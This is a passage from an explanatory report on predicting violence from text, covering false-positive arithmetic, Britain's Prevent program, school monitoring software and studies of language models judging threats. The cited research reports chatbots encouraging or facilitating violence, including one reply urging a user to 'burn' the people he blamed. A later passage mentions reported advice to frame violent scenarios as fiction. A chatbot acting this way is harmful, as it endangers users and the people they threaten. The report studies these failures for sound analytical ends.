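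Reviewing the flagged people is also a lot of work. At ten minutes per person, 900,000 people would take 150,000 hours, or a year's work for about 75 employees. A large company could afford to do that once a year, but to catch imminent violence it would have to screen continually. If the filter flagged 900,000 harmless people every week, the company would need about 3,750 full-time reviewers.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

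The 45 percent figure depends on the filter and the reviewer making independent errors, and they probably don't, because both read the same words. Both may wrongly flag a teenager who writes a realistic story about a school shooting, or a man who describes in detail what he'd like to do to his boss but would never do it.

If the filter and the reviewer make independent errors, the reviewer wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the harmless people the filter flagged. The table shows what happens if that share is larger.

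| Filter's false positives who also fool the reviewer | Attackers left | Harmless people left | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 729 | 900 | 45% |
| 1% | 729 | 9,000 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 729 | 90,000 | 0.8% |
| All of them | 810 | 900,000 | 0.09% |

In the last row, the reviewer agrees with the filter about everyone, so the second stage achieves nothing. Yet the reviewer could have a specificity of 99.9 percent across all users in every row, so a company that tested each stage separately and got 99.9 percent both times would not know which row described its system. To find out, it would have to test the reviewer on people the filter had already flagged.

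The base rate matters just as much. If one user in 10 million will attack, there are 90 attackers. The two independent stages catch 73 of them and still flag about 900 harmless people, so the positive predictive value falls from 45 percent to 7.5 percent. If the reviewer also wrongly flags 1 percent of the filter's false positives, it falls further, to 0.8 percent.

A company could raise the base rate by looking for any serious assault instead of only planned attacks. A larger share of its flags would then be right, but the typical case would be less extreme, and calling the police would be harder to justify.

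### How accurate are real tools?

Real assessments of violence risk fall far short of a specificity of 99.9 percent. The best-known evidence is *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour in 73 Samples Involving 24,827 People* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Tools for predicting violent offending had a sensitivity of 92 percent and a specificity of 36 percent. In the median sample, 41 percent of the people rated as moderate or high risk went on to commit a violent offense, compared with 9 percent of those rated as low risk.

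The tools were much better at identifying people who were probably safe than people who were dangerous. Even the 41 percent figure depended on a high base rate of offending. Nearly a quarter of the people in the samples offended over an average of about four years.

Pistone (2012), in *A Critical Review of Research Methods*, criticized the meta-analysis and argued that psychologists could predict violence better if they also considered personality traits. Perhaps they could, but the improvement would have to be enormous to matter at a base rate of one in a million. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, including Fazel, still described uncertainty about how well the tools perform in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (2023), although secure psychiatric hospitals use them routinely.

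If the second reviewer in the example were only as accurate as the tools in the 2012 meta-analysis, that reviewer would still flag about 745 of the 810 attackers and 576,000 of the 900,000 harmless people. The positive predictive value would rise only from 0.09 to 0.13 percent.

That comparison is somewhat unfair. A reviewer can use a stricter cutoff, which raises specificity and lowers sensitivity. The tools also mostly had to distinguish among offenders and psychiatric patients, which is much harder than telling a future attacker from somebody who wants a recipe. Most users presumably never write anything that sounds like a plan to hurt someone, so a filter with a specificity of 99.9 percent is believable. The reviewer's job is more like the one in the meta-analysis, because everyone in the queue has written something that looks dangerous, so the reviewer's 99.9 percent is the least believable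 accuracy figure in the example.

### Most threats never reach a team

School threat assessment avoids much of this problem because other people first reduce the number of students to be assessed. *Student Reports of Peer Threats of Violence* (Nekvasil and Cornell, 2012) surveyed 3,756 high school students. About 12 percent said someone had threatened them at school in the past 30 days. Of those students, 23 percent thought the threat was serious, 26 percent reported it to the school, and 9 percent said the other person carried it out.

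Roughly 450 students in the survey had received a threat, about 117 told the school, and about 41 said the threat was carried out. Maeng found that Florida schools assessed 0.91 percent of their students in a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey counted students who received threats and Florida counted students who made them. But the gap is so wide that school teams probably see only a small part of what students say to each other.

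Targets and friends usually know the person and heard the tone of voice, so they can dismiss many threats immediately. Software that reads every chat would have to assess all the statements that a friend would have laughed off. It might also catch some threats that frightened people don't report, since three-quarters of the threatened students told nobody at the school. The survey can't show how many of those unreported threats were dangerous.

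### Harmless, or stopped?

A company can't measure its accuracy from outcomes alone because, as in schools, intervening may have changed what the people it referred did. Suppose that police or counselors intervene with 1,000 people, and 10 of them later attack someone. Perhaps only those 10 would ever have attacked, and the intervention did nothing. Or perhaps 500 would have attacked, and the intervention stopped 490 of them. The records would show 10 attacks in both cases, but the positive predictive value would be 1 percent in the first and 50 percent in the second.

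To separate the two, researchers need to know what similar people do when nobody intervenes. The most direct way to find out is to test a filter without acting on its flags. Kim and colleagues did something similar in their hospital study, where nurses scored patients for two months before anyone acted on the scores. An AI company could run a new filter on old chats that nobody had reviewed at the time, then check which of the flagged users later committed violence.

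This would measure the filter's accuracy without the effect of any intervention, but it would mean matching harmless users' names to court records, a serious intrusion. The sample would also have to be very large. With a positive predictive value of 0.09 percent, 1,000 flagged users would include about one attacker, so researchers would probably have to count a more common outcome, such as any arrest for violence.

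Other study designs measure whether the intervention works. Researchers could, for example, randomly assign borderline cases to a mentor or to ordinary follow-up. They could not ethically do this with someone who has a gun and has chosen a date for an attack, so the trial would show nothing about the most dangerous cases.

A company could instead assign flagged cases to its reviewers at random. Some reviewers will be stricter than others, so researchers could compare later violence among people handled by strict and lenient reviewers. Nobody would have to withhold help deliberately. If the company used a numerical score, researchers could also compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it, who should be nearly as dangerous. Both methods show the effect only for borderline cases, but those are the cases that changing the threshold would affect.

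### 10,000 referrals a year in Britain

The British government's Prevent program has faced these problems for years. It aims to stop people from being drawn into terrorism, and teachers, doctors and other public employees have a legal duty to watch for people at risk. They report concerns to the police, and relatives and neighbors can do the same. Each report is called a referral. Specialist officers assess the referral and may pass it to a local panel, called Channel, with members from the police, schools, health services and social services. The panel can offer support such as mentoring, which the person may refuse.

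The table shows what happened to referrals in England and Wales in the year to September 2025. The referral and adoption figures come from STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*, and the panel and consent figures come from ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*.

| Stage | Number | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|
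| Referrals | 10,293 | 100% |
| Discussed by a panel | 2,159 | 21% |
| Adopted for support | 1,810 | 18% |
| Adopted, and the person consented | about 1,000 | about 10% |

A panel may adopt a case just to find out whether there is a risk, so the 18 percent is not the positive predictive value of a referral. The share also depends on how officials count adoptions. The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) gives an adoption rate of 17 percent for the year to March 2025, up from 7 percent the year before. Most of that increase came from a new rule that counts a case as adopted when the panel decides, before the person consents.

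A referral that goes no further isn't necessarily a mistake. In the year to March 2025, 6,999 referrals to Prevent ended before reaching a panel, and officers directed 62 percent of these to other services. England's Children's Commissioner found that 79 percent of the 4,715 referrals of children that year closed without progressing through Prevent. She argued that terrorism is rare but "troubled children with complex problems are sadly common". Many of these children were presumably false positives for terrorism but still needed help with something else.

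Prevent's successes are as hard to count as its errors. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) reports that the program has supported more than 6,000 people "away from violent ideologies" since 2015. Of the adopted cases from the year to March 2025 that had closed, 85 percent ended with no remaining concern about radicalization. But panels adopted some of these cases only to assess the person, and some of those people may never have been at risk.

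The National Audit Office, the government's independent spending watchdog, found evidence in *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) that support helps the people who receive it. The office concluded that it is "inherently difficult to prove" that Prevent reduces terrorism, and could not reach its usual verdict on value for money.

### The Southport attacker

On July 29, 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in northwest England. Teachers had referred him to Prevent three times, and officers had closed the case each time. The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025) reconstructs those decisions from police records.

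A teacher made the first referral in December 2019, when he was 13. He had admitted taking a knife to his previous school ten times, and he had searched for American school shootings on a school computer. Within a week, the police arrested him for attacking a pupil with a hockey stick while carrying a knife. A Prevent officer attended a meeting at which another police officer reported that the boy had planned to "finish him off" with the knife. Prevent officers visited the boy and asked about his searches, which he explained. They closed the case in January 2020 because they saw no terrorism concern and other agencies were already helping him.

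The second referral, in February 2021, concerned his social media posts. The third, that April, came after he searched for "London Bomb" during a lesson. Both times, an officer noted the earlier referrals but sought no further information and based the decision only on the text of the new referral. Each case closed in about two weeks.

The learning review found that officers had mostly followed the procedures but should have sent him to Channel. It also recommended more attention to repeat referrals. These seem to be a useful sign because they are rare within a single year. The 10,293 referrals in the latest year concerned 9,957 people, so at most 336 people, or about 3 percent, were referred more than once that year. More will have been referred several times over a longer period.

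The people who conducted the learning review and the later public inquiry already knew that he had killed. Even so, any team should have worried about a boy who had taken a knife to school ten times and spoken of killing a pupil. The Southport Inquiry (2026) found that agencies lost or diluted information about him and that none took responsibility for the danger he posed to others. It described "an inappropriate merry-go-round of referrals, assessments, case-closures and 'hand-offs'". A mental health service for young offenders and others at high risk closed his case without a structured assessment of the danger he posed.

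Officers also used too narrow a test. They looked for signs of terrorism, and a boy fascinated by massacres in general didn't clearly qualify. OpenAI's early rule had a similar weakness because it was based on imminent planning.

### A lower threshold or better information

After a case like this, people want a lower threshold. Referrals to Prevent rose by 39 percent in the year to September 2025. *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme* (Rennolds, 2026) says that a report by David Anderson, a former independent commissioner for Prevent, linked a surge early that year to publicity about Southport. Referrals for a fascination with extreme violence then fell from 286 in one quarter to 183 in the next, perhaps because schools were closed for the summer. The number of referrals therefore depends on who is watching as well as on how many people are dangerous.

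More referrals may catch more dangerous people, but they make each case harder to examine properly. The National Audit Office found that panels were discussing more borderline cases, which increased the risk that areas would decide similar cases differently. Since September 2024, officers and panels have used a new assessment framework. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) credits the framework with making decisions better and more consistent, but the audit office was still calling for an agreed view of thresholds in November 2026.

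Lowering the threshold enough to admit everyone in Rudakubana's position would require far more resources. In the year to March 2025, Prevent received 3,009 referrals in which officials identified no ideology, and panels adopted 132 of them. Adopting them all would have nearly tripled the number of Channel cases. Channel is also voluntary, so he and his parents might not have accepted its help.

The same trade-off is much worse for a chat filter. Suppose that a lower threshold raises the filter's sensitivity from 90 to 95 percent and reduces its specificity from 99.9 to 99 percent. The filter now catches 855 of the 900 attackers instead of 810, but it flags 9 million harmless people instead of 900,000. That is 180,000 more false positives for each additional attacker caught. A higher threshold would produce fewer false positives but miss more attackers.

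Better information can reduce both errors at once. Suppose the second reviewer in the original example can also find out whether a flagged user has a gun, a history of violence or a frightened family, and this raises sensitivity to 95 percent and specificity to 99.99 percent. The reviewer now keeps about 770 of the 810 attackers, up from 729, and only 90 harmless people, down from 900. The positive predictive value rises from 45 to 90 percent. These accuracy figures are invented. Outside information also makes the reviewer less likely to repeat the filter's mistakes, because the reviewer is no longer judging only the same words.

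In Southport, much of that information was already in official files, and an officer could have looked for it without lowering any threshold. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the police and OpenAI each held different pieces of the relevant information. A chat company would have to ask the police, a school or a relative for such information, and even a discreet question could make them suspicious of someone who has only written a story.

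## How well does software judge threats from text?

For about a decade, American schools have paid companies to scan students' writing. In one Kansas district, staff dismissed almost two-thirds of the resulting alerts. Language models can use context that a list of keywords can't, and on some mental health questions they match clinicians' judgments quite well. But nobody appears to have tested how well the models distinguish a person who will act on a threat from one who is joking, venting or writing a story.

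### From the scan to the school

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell this monitoring, including Gaggle, GoGuardian and Lightspeed Systems. Most work similarly. A district gives the company access to what students do online, which may include emails, documents, messages and web searches. Software scans this material for words or patterns that suggest danger, then sends school staff an alert with the student's name and the flagged content.

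At some companies, a person checks flags before the school sees them. Ten of the 14 companies said they used AI to flag students, but only six said they had a human review team. Two said their own staff responded to crises and could contact the police at their discretion. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* adds that 29 percent of the companies assigned risk scores to students, and that companies generally didn't define "concerning activity" clearly.

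*Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity* cites a survey in which nearly 90 percent of teachers said their school tracked students' activity in 2021–22. This tracking included staff watching students' screens in real time, so the share of schools using software that looks for threats may be lower.

Gaggle is one of the companies with human reviewers. It says "trained safety professionals" check flagged material for false positives before reporting it to schools, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A lawsuit by students in Lawrence, Kansas, alleges that Gaggle outsources this work to contractors.

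### What the alerts were about

The best figures on accuracy come from Lawrence, because the Associated Press obtained the district's records. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms about homework. Gaggle also wrongly flagged photography students for nudity. One student said it flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

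If Gaggle's staff checked these alerts as the company describes, these errors remained after two stages of screening. The software and the reviewer may both fail to identify a passage as part of an assignment, which a teacher would know immediately.

The other third of the alerts weren't all about dangerous students, since Gaggle also looks for signs of suicide, bullying and much else. An alert can be useful even if nobody was going to get hurt. School officials in Lawrence said the technology had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if there were 60, all within the ten months, they would be only 5 percent of the alerts.

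Gaggle flags far more students than threat assessment teams see. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, from an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, reports that nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, had a Gaggle alert in one year. That was about 10 percent of enrollment, or roughly 11 times the share of students whom Florida schools assessed for threats. At an arts school in the district, about one student in four had an alert. A counselor at Skyview High School said the alerts let her meet students she might not have met before. An AI company that flags a harmless user has no counselor nearby who can make similar use of the alert.

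In Polk County, Florida, a district with over 100,000 students, Gaggle sent the school safety program almost 500 alerts in four years. Lurye reports that the alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law for people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Some of these students may have been in grave danger, but the figures don't show how many. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center said that many children remember the experience as traumatic.

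Polk County's alert rate was also far below Vancouver's. Polk County's students are unlikely to be that much safer, so the safety program probably received only the most serious alerts. The number of alerts is therefore a poor measure of how many students are dangerous unless the threshold for sending an alert is known.

### Arrested over a joke

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican. One asked what she was planning for Thursday, and she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in jail overnight.

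The software was arguably right to flag this message, because the message names a day and a group of people to kill. A CSTAG team would also have taken it seriously at first, but would then have read the rest of the chat and talked to the girl and her friends, which might have settled the matter within an hour. Tennessee's law instead required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the district hadn't used the product as intended, and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment". His criticism of the response is fair, but the company could foresee that alerts would lead to arrests in a state with such a law.

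Another case in Lurye's article more closely resembles a referral by an AI company. A Florida girl joked about school shootings in a private story on Snapchat, a messaging app. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested the girl at school within hours. Nobody who knew her appears to have had a chance to explain the joke before the arrest.

### Claims of lives saved

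The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, notes the industry's claims that its products have saved thousands of students' lives, but cites the Associated Press's finding that no independent research supports them. The claims could be partly true, since schools sometimes find suicidal students through an alert. But a company can't tell from an alert whether the student would otherwise have died, just as a school team can't tell how many attacks it has prevented.

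RAND's *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023) is the best-known outside study. It examined how schools use the software and what people think of it, and found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. Parents, advocates and school staff told RAND they worried about privacy and the lack of research on accuracy, K-12 Dive reports. RAND recommended that districts track what happens to students after an alert.

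That would be a modest but useful start, because companies rarely disclose how many of their alerts are false. But it wouldn't show how many students in danger the software missed. To learn that, researchers would have to identify students who attempted suicide or attacked someone, then check whether the software had flagged them beforehand.

### 133 messages that looked violent

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model more directly, on real chats. The study used 391,562 messages from 19 people who had shown signs of delusion while using chatbots. The participants or their relatives had reported that the chats caused psychological harm. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored each message, using the three before it as context, from 0 to 10 on how well the message fitted each of 28 descriptions, including that the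 user expressed thoughts of harming others.

The researchers counted a message as violent only if Gemini scored it 9 or 10. Gemini flagged 133 messages, and two researchers read them all and confirmed 82, or 62 percent. It did better on suicidal thoughts, where they confirmed 69 of 81, or 85 percent. The researchers had revised the instructions many times to help Gemini separate roleplay from what users really meant, but they warn that it still confuses the two.

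The model wrongly flagged 51 of roughly 217,000 user messages, a specificity of about 99.98 percent, yet 38 percent of its flags for violence were wrong. The share of wrong flags would presumably be larger among ordinary users, who write violent statements less often.

The 82 correct flags show that a user expressed a violent thought, but not whether the user would have acted on it. The researchers read only a small sample of the messages Gemini hadn't flagged, so they couldn't tell how many violent statements it missed.

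Some of the confirmed statements would be hard to classify under OpenAI's rule on imminent harm. One user wrote, "She told me to kill them I will try. In a while." That expresses an intent to kill but gives no date and suggests no hurry. Another believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there or die trying. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back. It told him that if he still wanted to burn them after that, he should do it with her beside him.

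The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7 percent of cases where a user expressed violent thoughts, compared with 56.4 percent for self-harm. The paper gives inconsistent rates for how often they encouraged violence, 17 percent in the main text and a third in the introduction and a figure. Either rate is alarming, but the chats came from 19 people with unusually bad experiences, and most were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

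### Newer models, same conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models excerpts from these logs and had each one write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged the replies. The table shows how often some of the models discouraged violence or facilitated it, for example by advising how to carry it out.

| Model | Discouraged violence | Facilitated violence |
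|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.9% | 4.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 20.6% | 14.9% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o on both measures. The original chatbots are a poor baseline, because the researchers chose excerpts in which those chatbots had shown the behavior in question. The violence results also come from only 20 excerpts for the first column and 28 for the second, each set from four people. A reply that didn't discourage violence wasn't necessarily bad, since the user may have moved on to something else.

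GPT-5.4 also discouraged violence less often when the researchers included more of the earlier messages. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. A threat assessor would want to read as much of the history as possible, but in these tests more history made the chatbot's replies worse. *DelusionEval* didn't test whether a separate model that only reads the log would have the same problem. It might not, because it wouldn't be continuing the conversation.

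### Warning signs in pieces

People often reveal trouble gradually. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this changes how models respond. They wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as cooking and replying to a friend, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. One version put all five signs in the last message, and the other included one every five turns. Mental health support workers defined a good final reply, which ranged from gently suggesting help to putting the task aside.

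| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same replies in both versions, so the large drops are worrying. However, the standard was demanding, and GPT-5.5 at least suggested some support in 71 percent of the conversations where the signs were spread out. The researchers also tested the models without the extra instructions, memory and safety classifiers that companies add to their products.

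None of the scenarios involved a threat to someone else, but the same weakness would matter for such threats. If Owen had complained about his classmates on Monday, asked about gun cabinets on Tuesday and mentioned Friday on Wednesday, each message might have received an ordinary answer.

The experiment doesn't show whether the models failed to detect the signs or detected them and answered the question anyway. Peart and colleagues point out that under OpenAI's guidelines, its models should not override what the user asked for, which might explain some of the difference between companies. A model built only to look for danger in the whole conversation might do much better.

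### Agreement with clinicians

A model could do that job only if its judgments resembled those of trained people. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 151 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients. The cases involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and drug or alcohol misuse. GPT-4o then answered the same questions about each conversation, including how severe the risk was and how well the chatbot had responded.

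| Judgment | Two clinicians agreed | GPT-4o matched the clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of suicide risk | 65.7% | 77.5% |
| Severity of all four risks | 75.3% | 82.5% |
| Quality of the chatbot's responses | 89.4% | 94.2% |

The comparison favors GPT-4o over the clinicians because it is measured against their consensus, which cancels out some individual mistakes. Suppose three clinicians each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them will agree 82 percent of the time, but a fourth, equally accurate judge will match the majority about 88 percent of the time. So GPT-4o could be only as good as a typical clinician despite its lead of about five points in the last row.

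That would still be impressive for an old model. But the researchers used the same 151 conversations to calibrate and validate the judge, which may have raised its score. Two of the researchers also list a company, Kivira Health, as their affiliation. The study included no threats to others, which may be harder to judge, since Cornell's raters agreed only 70 percent of the time on whether a threat was transient or substantive.

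*Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) includes 12 threats to others, which four therapists wrote to be unambiguously high risk. The researchers gave the models each threat in a separate session. This test can show whether a model misses an obvious threat, but not whether it would mistake a joke or a violent short story for a real one.

A better test would give real, ambiguous threats to both language models and experienced threat assessors. School files would be a good source, because they often contain the student's exact words, the team's decision and what happened afterward. Researchers could show the model only the words first, then add the interviews and records. That would measure how much the added information matters, which is what an AI company most needs to know.

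### OpenAI's safety summaries

Some warning signs are spread across separate chats. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a partial solution in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. A model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of suicide risk or intent to harm others. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations if there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI says it keeps them for only a limited time.

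OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 16 percent in cases of harm to others and by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52 percent in cases of harm to others and by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm.

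These gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't publish the rates before and after. A 16 percent improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 50 to 58 percent, which would leave the system dangerous, or from 85 to nearly 99 percent, which would be excellent.

OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could be serious, since a false detail about an earlier conversation may be the only reason a later one looks threatening.

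In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't measure false positives. OpenAI didn't report, for example, how often the system wrote a summary about a harmless novelist. It also measured only ChatGPT's replies, so the results don't show whether the summaries help reviewers decide when to make a referral.

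The summaries might have helped with a user like the Tumbler Ridge shooter by recording ChatGPT's reported advice to present violent scenarios as fiction. But she had two accounts, and a note on the first would have been useless unless OpenAI had connected the two.

### Should somebody call the police?

Even if a model understands a situation, it may give strange advice about what to do. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) showed frames from 928 Amazon Ring home security videos to three models. They asked each model whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether somebody should call the police, asking each question three times per video.

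Gemini 1.0 recommended calling the police 46 percent of the time, and Claude 3 Sonnet 44 percent. GPT-4 refused to answer in 81 percent of cases and recommended it in only 4 percent. Gemini never labeled a video as showing a crime, although human viewers saw a theft or break-in in 365 of the videos. The models' advice also varied with the racial makeup of the neighborhood.

Gemini recommended calling the police in almost half of its answers without ever identifying a crime, so its advice can't have been based on a sensible reading of the videos. A person can sometimes see no crime and still reasonably call the police, for example when a stranger is trying car doors but nothing has gone missing yet.

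All three models are long out of date. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses one of GPT-4's answers from this study as an example, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current models. Newer models would probably recognize a theft more reliably. They might still differ on whether to call the police, because that decision also depends on how many needless police visits are acceptable to prevent one crime. A company that asks a model "should we tell the police?" lets the model decide how many are acceptable. It would be better to have the model report what it found and apply a threshold that people have chosen.

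### A scanner that can ask questions

Gaggle's software can only read what a student has written, but a chatbot can ask what the person meant, which is one of the first questions a CSTAG team asks.

*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot, Alongside, that screens students' messages for signs of suicide, violence and abuse. If it finds any, it tells the student that it is concerned about serious harm and asks, "did I get that right?" A student who says yes can choose "thinking of hurting someone else" from a list. For a severe problem, the chatbot gives the student a hotline number, helps write a safety plan and alerts school staff. If the student says no, a member of the company's clinical team reviews the chat within 24 hours.

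The last step is sensible, because a student who is planning an attack has a strong reason to say no. But the review could come too late if the danger is immediate. The other steps would also be harder for a general chatbot, since it may be unable to identify the user or alert school staff.

Current models can respond with good questions, though not all do. Vowels and colleagues tested 125 configurations of 33 models and scored them from 0 to 100. Almost all did well on clinical judgment, where the average was 99.8. On exploring the risk, which includes asking about it, the average was 79.9 and scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Many models' responses apparently sound supportive but don't draw out enough information about the danger.

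A chatbot can also influence the user it is assessing. If it helps an angry user imagine revenge, he may write things he would never have written alone, or become more willing to act. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* (2026) proposes a separate system to monitor whether a conversation is moving toward coping and seeking help or toward fixation and isolation. The system could bring in a human reviewer. The proposal concerns self-harm, but fixation is also one of the warning behaviors in the TRAP-18.

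A reviewer has to read the chatbot's messages as carefully as the user's. If the user brought up a weapon and a target without prompting, that is fairly strong evidence of intent. If the chatbot suggested both and the user wrote "yeah, maybe", that is much weaker evidence of what the user intended at the start, though he may still have become more dangerous by the end.

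## Who gets flagged more than others?

A system can be accurate on average and still wrongly flag some groups far more often than others. In American schools, Black students and students with disabilities make up a much larger share of threat assessments than of enrollment. After an assessment, schools in Florida treat students of different races roughly the same. But that doesn't establish whether the process is fair, because it doesn't explain why some students were assessed at all.

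### Who gets assessed

Maeng compared the 23,135 Florida assessments with enrollment in the same districts. Students in special education are those with an individualized education program (IEP), which federal law requires for many students with disabilities.

| Group | Share of enrollment | Share of assessments | Share of the group assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 21.2% | 36.5% | 1.5% |
| White | 35.3% | 36.5% | 0.9% |
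| Hispanic | 36.3% | 22.9% | 0.6% |
| In special education | 14.6% | 33.0% | 2.1% |

Black students were about 1.7 times as likely as White students to have a threat assessment, and students in special education were roughly three times as likely as other students. Another 9 percent of the assessed students had a 504 plan, which provides accommodations for a disability. *Referral rates for school threat assessment* (Cornell, Kerere and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that 41 percent of 15,301 assessments concerned students with disabilities.

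The gaps were larger in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Searchlight New Mexico, a news organization, reported in 2019 that students in special education made up 18 percent of enrollment and 56 percent of the year's 834 assessments. Black students made up 2.6 percent of enrollment and 9.6 percent of assessments.

Texas has much poorer data. In *School Safety and Threat Assessments*, a report for the advocacy group Texas Appleseed, Hairston and Stafford (2023) write that they asked 15 districts for a demographic breakdown and only Dallas and Houston supplied one. In Dallas, Black students accounted for 31 percent of the 90 assessments but 21 percent of enrollment. A third of the assessed students were in special education, yet the district reported no special education staff on its team.

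Some groups may make more threats, or people may report them for behavior they would ignore in others. Maeng notes that no study had tried to separate these explanations. Researchers could survey students about who had threatened them and compare the answers with the school's assessments. The rate for Hispanic students may be low because they make fewer threats, but staff may also miss some threats made in Spanish, and the students who made them would then miss out on help.

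### What happens after an assessment

The table gives Maeng's estimates of what happened to assessed students, adjusted for grade, sex, disability, family income and the team's rating of the threat. Police action means an arrest, a court charge or placement in juvenile detention.

| Outcome | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-school suspension | 24.0% | 27.9% | 26.9% |
| Expulsion | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
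| Change of school placement | 8.8% | 11.0% | 10.5% |
| Police action | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

These differences are small. *Behavioral Threat Assessment and Equity in Exclusionary School Discipline* (Cornell, Maeng and colleagues, 2025) used a different statistical model on about 19,000 assessed students in Florida. It also found slightly higher suspension rates for Black and Hispanic students, but no racial differences in expulsions or changes of placement.

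Before adjustment, 3.6 percent of assessed Black students faced police action, compared with 1.8 percent of assessed White students. The adjusted figures are nearly equal, but they mainly compare students within the same district. If Black students more often live in districts where police readily bring charges, the adjustment would hide the resulting disparity in who faces charges.

Even the raw racial gap is uncertain. Maeng counted 418 court charges. *Equity in Law Enforcement Actions Following a School Threat Assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2024) reports 77 in nearly the same set of cases and almost no raw difference by race. The two arrest counts nearly match, at 156 and 150, so the charges missing from the second count account for most of the disagreement.

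### Does threat assessment narrow racial gaps?

Maeng argues that threat assessment might reduce racial disparities in school discipline. Among students who had a threat assessment, Florida schools expelled Black students at 1.6 times the rate for White students, while the main text of her report gives a ratio of 2.4 for school discipline in general. However, an appendix gives the general ratio as 1.60, and its counts of expelled students support the lower figure.

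A bigger problem with the comparison is that the ratio for general discipline covers all enrolled students, while the ratio after an assessment covers only assessed students. The first ratio therefore includes any racial difference in who gets into trouble. To compare the two fairly, we have to multiply the second ratio by 1.7, because Black students were 1.7 times as likely to be assessed.

| Punishment | Black–White ratio, assessed students | Black–White ratio, all students, after a threat assessment | Black–White ratio, all students, any discipline |
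|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Expulsion | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 or 2.4 |

Measured this way, the gaps after threat assessments are no smaller than those in general discipline, so Maeng's comparison can't show that threat assessment narrows them. It also doesn't show that threat assessment widens them, because general discipline covers many kinds of misconduct besides threats.

The evidence on arrests is more favorable. Kerere and colleagues report that Black youths make up 21 percent of Florida's juvenile population and 53 percent of juvenile arrests, but only 38 percent of arrests after a threat assessment. The comparison is rough because juvenile arrests include theft and many other offenses.

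### How an adjustment can hide bias

Researchers adjust for the team's rating because schools should respond more strongly to more serious threats. But if the rating is biased, the adjustment can hide the bias.

Suppose a team assesses 100 Black students and 100 White students who have made equally serious threats. The team is biased and rates 40 of the Black students' threats as substantive, but only 20 of the White students'. The school then suspends half the students whose threats were rated substantive and a tenth of the rest.

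| | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended after a substantive rating | 20 of 40 | 10 of 20 |
| Suspended after any other rating | 6 of 60 | 8 of 80 |
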